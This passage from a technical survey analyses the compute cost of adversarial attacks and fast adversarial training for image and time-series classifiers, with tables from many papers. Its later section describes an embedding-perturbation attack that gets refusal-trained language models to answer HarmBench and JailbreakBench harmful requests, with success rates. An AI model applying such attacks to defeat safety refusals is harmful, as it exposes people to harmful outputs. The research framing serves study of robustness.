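3. computes a second input gradient in the same backward pass that supplies the weight gradients for training.

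Two gradients at nearby points give the same kind of information as a finite-difference product, and training needs the second backward pass anyway. The method also keeps a running coefficient that tracks how close to linear the loss is. The paper's title calls the resulting second-order attacks "free", which is roughly right when compared with one-step adversarial training that already uses two gradients per batch.

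*Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (2026) addresses attackers who cannot compute gradients. It estimates curvature from the model's outputs, using three queries per iteration. One of its experiments is a black-box attack on a two-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST. This network is far smaller than the ImageNet networks on which white-box attackers have tried using curvature.

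## What iterative generation costs when many examples are needed

The strongest gradient attacks compute hundreds or thousands of gradients for each input. For one photograph that hardly matters. For a test set or a training run, the total is a product of several factors:

cost = inputs × targets × restarts × penalty values × steps × cost per step

"Targets" is the number of wrong classes the attacker tries for each input. "Penalty values" is the number of values tried for c, in attacks that use c to weigh distance against error. Each step usually requires one gradient, which takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

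### Ten thousand images

The test sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 each hold 10,000 images. The table applies the formula to them.

| Attack | Gradients per image | Gradients for 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 1 | 10,000 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 200,000 |
| PGD, 50 steps, 10 restarts | 500 | 5 million |
| Carlini–Wagner, 20 values of c, 10,000 steps each | 200,000 | 2 billion |
| The same, aimed at each of 9 wrong classes | 1.8 million | 18 billion |

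Rony's group published timings for four runs on ImageNet, which used between 48 and 21,309 gradients per image. All four computed about 167 gradients per second, so the running time depended almost entirely on the number of gradients. At that rate, attacking 10,000 images takes 20 minutes with 20-step PGD and 139 days with the Carlini–Wagner search using 20 penalty values.

An attacker who needs only one success may not mind the time. The longest search for one target takes 20 minutes per image at the same rate, and the attacker can stop as soon as it works or switch to an easier photograph. Someone evaluating a network has to attack every image. In an untargeted attack, they can drop an image once the network misclassifies it, so if the first of ten restarts succeeds on half the images, the average is at most 5.5 restarts per image instead of 10. Images that the network never misclassifies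 take all ten restarts, so a robust network takes more computation to test than a weak one. People who train networks on adversarial examples need the most computation, because they need new examples throughout training.

### Steps run in sequence, inputs in parallel

A graphics card can process many images at once, applying each weight it loads to the whole batch. A single image would leave most of the card's arithmetic units idle. Larger batches increase the number of images processed per second until the card is fully occupied or runs out of memory.

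Batching does not shorten any single search, because each step starts from the image that the previous step produced. If a forward and backward pass takes 10 milliseconds, a search of 10,000 steps takes 100 seconds, however many GPUs are available. A thousand GPUs could finish a thousand such searches in the same 100 seconds.

Different targets and restarts are independent, so they can run in parallel, as different inputs can. Penalty values can also run in parallel if the attacker fixes the list in advance. If the attacker uses bisection, each value depends on whether the previous one succeeded, so they must run one after another, and 20 values take 33 minutes in the example above.

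### Why the L-BFGS attack is slow

MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.lbfgs*, part of an attack library from Huawei, processes images one at a time and can run the optimizer many times for each. It first sets c, which multiplies the error, to 0.00002 and runs L-BFGS-B with the settings that Tabacof and Valle used, 15 stored pairs and at most 150 iterations. If the result does not fool the network, the program doubles c and starts again from the original image, up to 30 times. An image that needs c to be about 1 takes 17 runs, of which the first 16 fail.

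At the limit, that is 4,500 iterations per image, or 45 million for 10,000 images. Each iteration computes at least one gradient, and more when the line search rejects a step. This implementation also runs a separate forward pass for the loss, so each evaluation takes about as much compute as three forward passes instead of two.

Its running time is nevertheless a poor measure of the method's speed. The solver receives a loss that combines the distance and c times the cross-entropy, but the gradient it receives omits the distance term and the factor c. The line search may therefore reject steps that a matching gradient would have avoided.

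L-BFGS does not need an especially large number of gradients, since its 4,500 iterations are far fewer than the 200,000 gradients of the longest Carlini–Wagner search. The larger difference is that L-BFGS uses a batch less efficiently than PGD or Adam. PGD and Adam apply the same operations to every image at every step, while L-BFGS needs a separate history and step length for each image. If nine images in a batch of ten accept the first trial step and the tenth needs five trials, the program must either compute 50 gradients when 14 would do, or keep regrouping the images that still need trials.

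One could instead join the ten images into a single list of variables and run L-BFGS once. The images would then share one step length and one set of scaling numbers, so a step too long for one image would slow progress on the other nine.

*Security Matters*, a survey of the field by Li, Li and colleagues (2018), instead attributes the attack's "huge computation cost" to the need to estimate the Hessian matrix. But L-BFGS estimates curvature from past positions and gradients, without computing second derivatives. MindSpore's program passes the solver only a loss and a gradient.

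*Deferred Poisoning* (2024) reports that computing a true Hessian for CIFAR-10 images took about 8 seconds on an NVIDIA 3090 Ti graphics card. Using a Hessian-vector product instead of the full matrix cut this to about 0.008 seconds. The survey's explanation would apply to an attack that computed the full matrix, but the L-BFGS attack is slow because it solves repeatedly, runs line searches and works poorly with batches.

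### Adversarial training multiplies the cost

Training processes images in small groups called minibatches and updates the weights after each one. In adversarial training, the trainer attacks every image in a minibatch before using it, so the number of attacks is the number of training images times the number of epochs, or complete passes through the training set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the original PGD training run on it lasted about 205 epochs, for a total of about 10.25 million attacks. At seven steps per attack, that requires about 72 million gradients.

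This explains why Goodfellow and colleagues considered L-BFGS too expensive for the inner loop of training. In the DeepFool comparison, L-BFGS took over 50 seconds per image on one CIFAR-10 network. At that speed, 10.25 million examples would take 16 years. (The test ran on a laptop, but even a machine a hundred times faster would need two months.)

The trainer cannot make the examples once and reuse them, because they fool the network less often as its weights change. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore kept generating new ones against the current network. Fast-sign examples made for their original MNIST network fooled it 89.4% of the time, but fooled an adversarially trained network only 19.6% of the time.

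However, a perturbation made in one epoch still works fairly well against the network in the next. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses this in its method, ATTA, which carries perturbations over from epoch to epoch so that each attack continues from an earlier one.

An ordinary training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes. In adversarial training, an attack of K steps adds the equivalent of 2K forward passes if the software skips the weight gradients, or 3K if it does not. Adversarial training therefore takes between 1 + 2K/3 and 1 + K times as long as ordinary training, or 7.7 to 11 times for ten steps. Hou and colleagues estimated in 2025 that it takes about 10 times as long. For evaluation, they estimated that attacks of 20 to 100 steps take 40 to 200 times as much computation as an ordinary prediction.

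Measured times agree with the formula, which predicts that adversarial training takes 5.7 to 8 times as long as ordinary training. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that ordinary training on CIFAR-10 took 780 minutes and training on seven-step PGD examples took 5,418, or 6.9 times as long. On ImageNet, adversarial training had required too much computation for most groups. The paper cites two earlier projects that used 53 and 128 graphics cards.

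### "Free" training

Fast-sign training needs just one attack gradient per example, but the networks it produced usually resisted only one-step attacks. Shafahi and colleagues looked for a way to take many attack steps without computing extra gradients.

A training step already computes nearly everything that the input gradient needs, so a single backward pass can update both the weights and the perturbation. The difficulty is that each image then gets only one attack step before training moves on. Their method, called "free" training, solves this by repeating each minibatch:

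1. Add the current perturbation to the minibatch, and compute the weight gradients and the input gradient in one backward pass.
2. Update the weights.
3. Move the perturbation by ε in the direction of the input gradient's sign, and clip it to the limit ε.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until the network has seen the minibatch m times, then go on to the next one, starting from the last perturbation.

The trainer divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total number of weight updates unchanged. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 8/255.

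| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| Seven-step PGD | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

Eight repeats matched the robustness of PGD training in about a seventh of the time, but ordinary accuracy was 1.3 points lower. More repeats brought no further gain and meant that the network saw each image in fewer separate passes. On ImageNet, the method took two days on four GPUs and reached 40% accuracy against PGD attacks. Researchers still use it, for example to train the robust models in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

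### YOPO: most attack steps in the first layer

*You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) saves computation differently. The perturbation affects later layers only through the first layer's output. By the chain rule, the input gradient is therefore the product of the derivative of the loss with respect to that output and the derivative of that output with respect to the input. Computing the first derivative requires a pass through the whole network, while computing the second requires only the first layer.

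YOPO calculates the part of the gradient that takes the most computation once, holds it fixed for n attack steps, and recalculates only the rest at each step. It does this m times per minibatch. With m = 5 and n = 3, an image gets 15 attack steps from five full passes, and each full pass also contributes to the weight update.

The saving depends on the first layer. If that layer only multiplies by weights and adds biases, its derivative is the same for every input. The n steps then all point the same way and, apart from clipping, amount to one longer step. The steps can change direction only if the layer includes an activation such as ReLU.

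On MNIST, YOPO took 250 seconds to reach a level of robustness that took 40-step PGD training more than 1,250 seconds. Training with fewer PGD steps did not achieve the same robustness, as a network trained with five steps kept only 42.39% accuracy under a 40-step attack. Zhang and colleagues report that, across MNIST and CIFAR-10, YOPO needs about a fifth to a quarter of the computing time of PGD training.

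They also point out that free training is nearly YOPO with n = 1. In their tests, YOPO took about two thirds as long as free training, but when Shafahi and colleagues used the same network width and batch size for both, the robust accuracies were almost identical, at 48.03% for free training and 47.98% for YOPO. The extra first-layer steps seem to have saved some time without making the network more robust.

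### One step from a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, went back to using a single signed gradient step. There is little reason for a perturbation made for one minibatch to suit the next, so they suspected that free training worked mainly because each attack started from a nonzero perturbation. They moved every component of the input by a random amount between −ε and ε, took one signed step of length α, and clipped the result.

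The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. To speed up training, all six runs used half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, which allows fewer epochs. The test attack was PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

| Training attack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of ε, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
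| One step of ε, random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| One step of 1.25ε, random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| One step of 2ε, random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues say the random-start method is as effective as PGD training. On MNIST the two were nearly equal, even when an exact verification method replaced the attack. At ε = 0.1, it certified 96.8% of the images for the one-step network and 96.7% for the PGD network. But in the table above, PGD training is 4.6 points ahead.

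The paper's best-known result is training a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy in six minutes, compared with 4,966 minutes for the original PGD code on the same hardware. Most of the speedup came from the two accelerations and a different network, which together let seven-step PGD training reach 45% in 17.5 minutes, about 284 times faster than the original code. Switching to a single-step attack made training another 2.8 times faster.

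On ImageNet with ε = 2/255, the single-step method took 12 hours and had 43.4% accuracy under PGD. Free training took 52 hours and had 43.3% accuracy under PGD, but was 3.5 points more accurate on unaltered images. The single-step method saved part of that time by training on smaller images in the early epochs.

### The sudden loss of robustness

Two of the single-step runs in the table ended with no robustness. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero, often within one epoch, while the network still resists the one-step attack used to train it.

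*SORA* reports that such a network, trained with ε = 8/255, still classified most images correctly when the fast-sign step was 6/255 long, but often failed when the step was only 2/255. The network had learned to resist longer steps but not shorter ones, so an attack that takes smaller steps finds perturbations that fool it.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a thesis, describes "abnormal" training examples, for which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. A few appear as an early sign of the collapse, when the classifier is only slightly distorted. The thesis proposes a penalty that discourages them.

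Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start helps because training examples need to cover the whole allowed region. A plain fast-sign step moves every component by exactly ε, so training never includes smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, concluded that such diverse examples are not crucial. In their view, the random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter on average, and the linear approximation behind the single step is more accurate over a short distance.

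The table is consistent with both explanations. If the random start is uniform and we ignore the box constraint, the typical L2 length of the perturbation is 82% of the maximum for a step of ε and 89% for a step of 1.25ε. With a step of 2ε, clipping puts every component at its limit, so the length is 100% of the maximum, as it is with no random start. Only these last two settings collapsed, and they are also the only ones that never produce intermediate values.

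If the length explanation is right, a random start should stop being enough as ε grows, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it does. At ε = 16/255, random-start training gave 22.24% accuracy under PGD, compared with 30.65% for ten-step training.

*SORA* favors the diversity explanation and attributes the failure to perturbations of a fixed size and direction, but its own tests give more support to the importance of length. The method lengthens its attack step while the loss stays nearly linear and shortens it otherwise. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, the full method had 45.56% accuracy under ten-step PGD. Removing the random choice of step for each component lowered accuracy to 45.35%, while removing the rule for the step length lowered it to 17.23%.

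Tests on PathMNIST also showed that earlier remedies depended heavily on the usual test datasets. Under AutoAttack, two earlier single-step methods that do well on CIFAR-10 kept only 1.9% accuracy on PathMNIST, while the method from *SORA* kept 35.5%. A search over the earlier methods' settings found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and the standard datasets.

### Work on the collapse in 2025 and 2026

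You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, leave the cheap attack alone and change the training loss. Let z be the network's logits for the original image and z′ its logits for the altered one. Instead of the loss at z′, training minimises

loss(z) + (z′ − z)·∇loss(z) + ¼‖z′ − z‖².

The cross-entropy's curvature is at most ½ in any direction of the logits, so this expression is at least as large as loss(z′). Minimising it also tends to reduce how much the logits change when the image changes. You and Lee report that minimising it made several existing fast methods more robust without much extra training time. But the bound applies only to the altered image the fast attack found, so it cannot rule out a worse one that the attack missed.

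Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse by saving the weights every 100 minibatches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The similarity between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to zero.

Pan then interpolated in a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along the way, while the network lost about 70% of its robustness. The loss therefore has almost no slope for training to follow back to the robust weights. The running average, which most fast training code already keeps, stayed robust throughout.

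To remedy this, the program measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 validation images after every epoch. If accuracy is more than eight points below its best value so far, the program resets the weights to their running average. The result depends heavily on timing. In one run, a threshold of eight points led to a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.61%, while with a threshold of ten the reset came one epoch later and final accuracy was 7.94%. The reset works only if the average is still robust, so it cannot fix plain fast-sign training, where the average drifts as well.

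Pan compares this method with results from *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), which tested more than twenty fast methods with the same networks, training settings and data. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| Multi-step PGD, averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |
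| Fast sign, no random start | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| Fast sign, random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| Free | 44.34% | 21.76% | 13.51% |
| LIET, a 2025 single-step method | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |

(Plain fast-sign training scores well above zero because the benchmark keeps the best weights from each run, which usually date from before the collapse.)

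The best fast methods now match multi-step training, but they save less time than the early papers suggested. A run of Pan's method takes 1.05 hours because its loss needs three forward passes for each image. The strongest methods with two passes take 0.7 to 0.8 hours, and PGD training takes about two hours. The resets mattered only on CIFAR-10, where half the runs collapsed without them. None of the four runs with resets collapsed there, but as Pan notes, four runs are too few to rule out a collapse rate as high as 53%.

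Single-step training takes less compute, but it requires a test that takes more. During the collapse, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, so a trainer who relied on that attack would have thought the network was improving. The ten-step check takes 10,000 gradients per epoch, about a tenth of what single-step training uses. Even this check failed in one of Pan's runs, where accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed high on the validation images after the network had lost its robustness on the test images.

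## 2017 to 2026: ways to avoid a full search for every example

Even the fastest adversarial training computes at least one input gradient for every example. Other methods do most of the computation once, in advance, so each later example needs little or no search. This approach, called amortisation, saves time only if the attacker needs enough examples to make up for the initial computation.

Suppose a search takes s seconds per example, while an amortised method takes T seconds to prepare and then r seconds per example. For N examples, the search takes N·s seconds and the amortised method takes T + N·r. The totals are equal when

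N = T / (s − r).

Below this break-even number, the search is faster overall. If preparation takes an hour, saving 10 seconds per example makes up for that time after 360 examples, but saving one millisecond per example does so only after 3.6 million. Amortisation is therefore much easier to justify when it replaces a long search than when it replaces a single gradient step. The rule also assumes that both methods produce equally good examples, which is rarely true.

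### One perturbation for many images

The simplest way to avoid a search is to add the same perturbation to every input. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a perturbation v, no larger than a set limit, that changes a network's answer on most natural images. Their algorithm builds it up from a set of training images:

1. Start with v = 0.
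2. Add v to the next image. If the network's answer differs from its answer on the original, go on to the next image.
3. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find a small extra perturbation that changes the answer, and add it to v.
4. If v is now larger than the limit, move it to the nearest point within the limit.
5. Keep going through the images until v changes the answer on the desired share of them.

A universal perturbation has to be large enough to change the class of the most resistant input. In the two-input network from the first section, if we ignore the box constraint, raising both inputs by just over 0.167 changes the class at (1, 1), but at (0.4, 0.4) both must rise by more than 0.767. Raising both by 0.8 works at either point, so a universal perturbation exists for this pair, but it is almost five times as large as the first point needs.

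For ImageNet networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli's group computed the perturbation v from 10,000 training images and tested it on 50,000 others. They limited its L-infinity norm to 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

| Network | Share of test images whose label changed |
|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% |

Each pass through the training images takes at most 10,000 DeepFool runs, and afterwards each new example takes only an addition. The method therefore needs fewer runs than applying DeepFool to every new image once there are more than about 10,000 new images per training pass, or fewer if the training set is smaller. With only 500 training images, fewer than one per class, the perturbation still changed GoogLeNet's classification of more than 30% of the test images.

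The drawback is a larger perturbation. In a second test, the limit was an L2 length of 2,000, about 4% of the length of an average image. This is roughly 15 to 20 times the length of the perturbations that DeepFool computed for each image on CaffeNet and GoogLeNet.

Universal perturbations were still far more effective than noise. On CaffeNet, a random perturbation of length 2,000 changed about 10% of the answers, compared with 85% for the universal one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the decision boundary. They computed the shortest adversarial perturbation for many images and found that most of these directions lay close to a subspace with few dimensions. A random perturbation from such a subspace, with 100 dimensions, changed the answer on 38% of new images.

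Universal perturbations also transferred to other networks, though less well. The one for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of the answers on each of the other five networks, while the one for GoogLeNet changed between 39% and 46%. Training VGG-F further on images with universal perturbations gave limited protection. A new perturbation computed for the retrained network still changed 76.2% of its answers, and this rose to 80.0% after a second round of the same training.

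The attacker has little control over the wrong answer, however. GoogLeNet assigned most perturbed images to a few dominant labels that the algorithm had not targeted. Recent attacks on models that answer questions about images have a similar weakness. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) tested universal attacks on four open models, using 6,615 pairs of responses. The attack disturbed the response in 66.4% of the pairs, but the attacker's intended content appeared in any form in only 0.756%, and word for word in two cases. Success rates for universal attacks therefore need careful reading. *LAMP* (2026), for example, reports about 70% for a universal perturbation against models that take several images at once, even with either of two defences in place.

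### Networks trained to produce perturbations

A generator is a second network that the attacker trains to turn any input into an adversarial one. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a generator g against a classifier f by minimising, over many images,

β·distance(g(x), x) + distance(f(g(x)), r(f(x))).

The first term keeps the altered image close to the original. In the second, r takes the classifier's probabilities for the original image, raises the target class to 1.5 times the highest of them, and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. The generator therefore learns to produce images for which the classifier ranks the target class first and keeps the other classes in their original order. Backpropagation carries the derivative through the frozen classifier to the generator's weights. After training, each example takes one forward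 pass through the generator, which requires less computation than a fast-sign step unless running the generator takes about twice as much computation as running the classifier.

Each generator aims at one class, so Baluja and Fischer trained ten for MNIST. The constant β controls a trade-off between success and similarity. With one generator design, lowering β from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the average success rate from 69.1% to 95.9%, but the altered digits looked less like the originals.

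On ImageNet, the generators attacked Inception ResNet v2 with four target classes. Those that redrew the whole image succeeded on 57% to 92% of the test images. Those that only added a perturbation succeeded on 43% to 86% for three of the classes and almost none for the fourth, "volcano". The perturbation-only generators mostly ignored the input and added nearly the same pattern to every image, in effect a universal perturbation.

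We can estimate the break-even number from the training run, which used 128,000 images per generator. For each image, the classifier processed the original and the altered version and ran one backward pass. That is equivalent to about three forward passes per image, or 384,000 in total. A 20-step attack takes the equivalent of 40 forward passes per example, so the generator breaks even after at least 9,600 examples. Compared with the fast gradient sign method, it breaks even after at least 192,000. Both figures are for a single target class, and both are underestimates because they leave out the generator's own computation.

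The generators were also much less effective against networks they had not trained against. On MNIST, one set succeeded on 82.5% of images against its own classifier, but on only 7.7% to 28.9% against four others. The success rate was 15.7% against one of those four that had the same architecture and differed only in its starting weights. Training against three classifiers together raised the rates on two unseen ones to 34.7% and 64.1%.

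### AdvGAN

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added a third network, called a discriminator, which learns to distinguish altered images from real ones. Their method, AdvGAN, trains the generator G to minimise

loss for the target class + α·(discriminator term) + β·max(0, ‖G(x)‖ − c).

The discriminator term falls when the discriminator mistakes altered images for real ones. The last term penalises a perturbation only when its L2 length exceeds c. On MNIST, the full objective gave a success rate of 98.3%. The rate was 91.1% without the discriminator and 86.2% with an ordinary length penalty similar to Baluja and Fischer's.

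AdvGAN produced 1,000 examples in less than 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for the fast gradient sign method and more than three hours for an optimisation attack like Carlini and Wagner's. These times exclude training. If training took an hour, AdvGAN would be faster overall than the optimisation attack after about 330 examples. It would be faster than the fast gradient sign method only after 60 to 72 million, so an attacker would need a reason besides speed to choose it over that single-step method.

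A generator can match a long search on a network it has trained against. On the adversarially trained MNIST network that Mądry's group published, AdvGAN's generator lowered accuracy to 88.93%. The group's own longest PGD search, which used 2,000 gradients per image, lowered it to 89.3%.

AdvGAN does much worse against networks it was not trained to attack. When Xiao and colleagues made examples against undefended networks and tested them on adversarially trained versions, AdvGAN's success rates were between 5.6% and 18.7% on MNIST and between 14% and 29% on CIFAR-10. It still beat the fast-sign and optimisation attacks in 14 of the 15 comparisons, so all three attacks lost most of their effect when the weights changed.

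### GENADA: generators for time series

Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, applied the idea in August 2026 to time series, such as a record of household power use. They attacked classifiers with two classes, so the generator's aim is simply to make the frozen classifier choose the other class. During training the perturbation is

δ = ε·tanh(G(x)),

which keeps every change between −ε and ε and has a usable slope. After training, the attack replaces tanh with the sign function, so each value moves by exactly ε.

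An iterative version, iGENADA, applies the generator T times and changes the input by at most ε/T each time. Backpropagating through all the steps would use a lot of memory, so training starts with three steps, adds one per epoch and computes gradients only through the last three.

The table averages the published results over three target networks for each dataset. Each cell gives the share of test series whose predicted class changed. The iterative fast-sign attack used ten steps.

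| Attack | PowerCons | GunPoint | Strawberry | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 37.5% | 49.1% | 56.0% | 47.5% |
| Iterative fast sign | 55.8% | 92.6% | 91.2% | 79.9% |
| GENADA | 43.4% | 78.6% | 90.4% | 70.8% |
| iGENADA | 66.3% | 81.8% | 72.9% | 73.7% |

GENADA clearly beat the single gradient step but was nine points behind the iterative attack. Baronov's group calls the quality comparable, but that description fits Strawberry, the largest dataset, better than the other two. The comparison also favours the generators, because the published figures are the best among several generator designs. On one PowerCons network, the iterative attack changed only 11.3% of the answers, while a single step changed 36.1%. More steps should not make an attack that much weaker, so the iterative attack may have had a gradient problem like those described earlier.

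Baronov and colleagues report that GENADA and iGENADA both generated perturbations faster than the gradient attacks. If the generator is about as large as the classifier, GENADA needs one forward pass per series, while ten gradient steps need the equivalent of 20 forward passes. iGENADA with 15 steps needs 15 passes, only a quarter fewer than the ten gradient steps.

The datasets are so small that it is hard to make up for the computation spent on training GENADA. PowerCons has 180 training series, and the attacks stopped improving after 10 to 100 epochs. If each training example takes five forward passes in each epoch (three for the generator and two for the classifier), GENADA would have to attack roughly 470 to 4,700 series before it used less total computation than the ten-step attack, and the test set has only 180.

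A third version needs the classifier's gradients only at the start. It runs the iterative attack once on the training series, stores the perturbations and trains a generator to reproduce them. One generator design had a higher success rate than the stored attack on two Strawberry networks, although the paper describes the stored attack's rate as an upper bound. A generator can exceed that rate if it doesn't reproduce the perturbations exactly.

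The paper also tries to bound how much lower the classifier's loss is when a generator misses the best perturbation. Its proof gives a bound of Lη²/2 for a miss of distance η, where L limits how fast the gradient changes. This bound is too small, because L is zero for a linear loss and the bound then allows no reduction, but a perturbation that falls short by η in the gradient's direction lowers the loss by η times the gradient's length.

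### Skipping layers that have barely changed

An attacker can also keep the search but reduce the computation in each step. Hou and colleagues measured how much the inputs to each layer of a ResNet-18 changed from one PGD step to the next. By the fifth step, the inputs changed by 0.7% to 9.5% in an ordinary network, depending on the layer, and by less than 1% in every layer of an adversarially trained one. Most of the computation in each forward pass therefore repeats the previous pass.

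Their attack, Spiking-PGD (October 2025), sets a threshold ρ. If a_t is the input to a layer at step t, the attack recomputes the layer only when

‖a_t − a_(t−1)‖ / ‖a_t‖ ≥ ρ,

and otherwise reuses the layer's previous output. The reuse breaks backpropagation, because a stored output does not depend on the current input and so has a derivative of zero. The attack restores the derivative by hand. It takes the gradient with respect to the stored output and multiplies it by the transpose of the layer's weights, as if it had just computed the layer. This "surrogate gradient" made the attack much stronger when it skipped many layers.

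The threshold applies only to the change since the previous step, so small changes can add up without triggering a recomputation. Suppose the attack on the two-input network starts at (1, 1) and raises both inputs by 0.01 per step, which changes the first layer's input by about 1% each time. With a threshold of 2%, the attack would never recompute the layer, and the stored score would still be 1 when the real score turned negative at step 17. This does no harm here because the gradient is the same all the way to the boundary, but near a unit that switches on or off, the attack could follow an outdated gradient.

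Hou's group found Spiking-PGD stronger than PGD and two similar attacks on three image datasets when all used the same amount of computation, as the group measured it. The advantage was largest when little computation was available. The group also used Spiking-PGD in adversarial training, with a threshold that starts at 0.1 and falls to zero. The third column gives the share of layer computations that the attack carried out in full.

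| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on unaltered images | Full computations | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 80.18% | 100% | 48.75% |
| Spiking-PGD, slow decay | 85.25% | 28% | 43.66% |
| Spiking-PGD, medium decay | 82.33% | 44% | 47.45% |
| Spiking-PGD, faster decay | 81.09% | 56% | 48.88% |

The paper's main claim is comparable performance with 30% of the original budget. Its detailed results do not support this for robustness, since the run that used 28% lost five points. The text attributes the "under 30%" figure to the medium schedule, but the results show that this schedule used 44%. Matching ordinary PGD training took about half of the full computations.

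The saving in total arithmetic is probably smaller still, because the surrogate gradient requires a multiplication in every layer during the backward pass, even where the attack skipped the forward computation. If the percentages count only forward computations, ten-step adversarial training at 44% would still need about three quarters of the usual arithmetic. Hou and colleagues do not measure running time.

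### Predicting the gradient instead of computing it

Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, removed the backward pass altogether. They run the network only as far as an intermediate layer, take the numbers h that this layer receives, and estimate the input gradient with a linear formula:

gradient ≈ A·h + b.

The researchers fit the matrix A and the vector b with ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalizes large coefficients, using examples whose true gradients they have computed. A fast-sign step then uses the sign of the predicted gradient.

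The hidden units of the two-input network carry some of the information needed to predict the gradient. At (1, 1) their outputs are (2, 1) and the score's gradient is (−1, −5). At (0.4, 0.4) the outputs are (2, 0) and the gradient is (2, −2). The formula (2, −2) + h2·(−3, −3), where h2 is the second output, fits both points exactly. At (0.6, 0.6), where h2 is 0.2, it predicts (1.4, −2.6), but the true gradient is still (−1, −5). The first component has the wrong sign, so a small signed step of size ε still lowers the score, but by 4ε instead of 6ε.

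Ciosek and colleagues prove that a linear formula gives the best possible prediction in an infinitely wide network, under some further assumptions. For real networks, least squares guarantees only the best linear prediction, and a nonlinear one might do better.

They tested the method on language models that refuse harmful requests, using prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection of such requests. A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. The attack changes these numbers slightly to obtain a harmful answer, so the attacker needs access to the embeddings and not just a chat window. The table compares one-step attacks.

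| Model | Gradient | Success rate | Prompts per second | Successes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | exact | 12.6% | 5.1 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | predicted | 6.8% | 60.5 | 4.11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | exact | 24.5% | 6.3 | about 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | predicted | 11.6% | 73.4 | 8.49 |
| Llama-2-7B | exact | 18.6% | about 7.4 | 1.37 |
| Llama-2-7B | predicted | 15.4% | 47.4 | 7.28 |

On Qwen3-4B, the attack processed prompts 12 times as fast but succeeded about half as often, so it produced 6.3 times as many successes per second. Dropping the backward pass alone would only roughly double the speed. Much of the remaining speedup comes from stopping the forward pass early.

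Taking more steps did not recover the lost success rate. With ten steps on Qwen3-4B, attacks using exact gradients succeeded on 35.6% of the prompts, while those using predicted gradients succeeded on 3.9%. Ciosek's group suggests that the errors compound from step to step. The method therefore speeds up an already fast, weak attack but weakens it further, and does not achieve the results of a long search with less computation.

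It was also less reliable on JailbreakBench, a second collection, with 50 test prompts per model. On Qwen3-4B and Llama-2-7B, all six types of attack failed on every prompt when they used predicted gradients, while the best attacks with exact gradients succeeded on 30% and 26% of prompts, respectively. On Qwen2.5-3B, using predicted instead of exact gradients lowered the fast-sign attack's success rate from 22% to 4%, but raised that of an attack that followed the gradient itself under an L2 limit from 8% to 22%.

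The accuracy of the predicted gradients doesn't easily explain that rise. They matched the true gradient's sign on 64.5% of the components, compared with 50% for guessing, and had a cosine similarity of 0.43 with it. For a linear score, an L2 step in the predicted direction would have only 43% of the effect of an equal step along the true gradient. The inaccurate gradient still did better than the exact one, which suggests that the target score is a poor guide to whether the model will give a harmful answer.

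### When gradient prediction pays off

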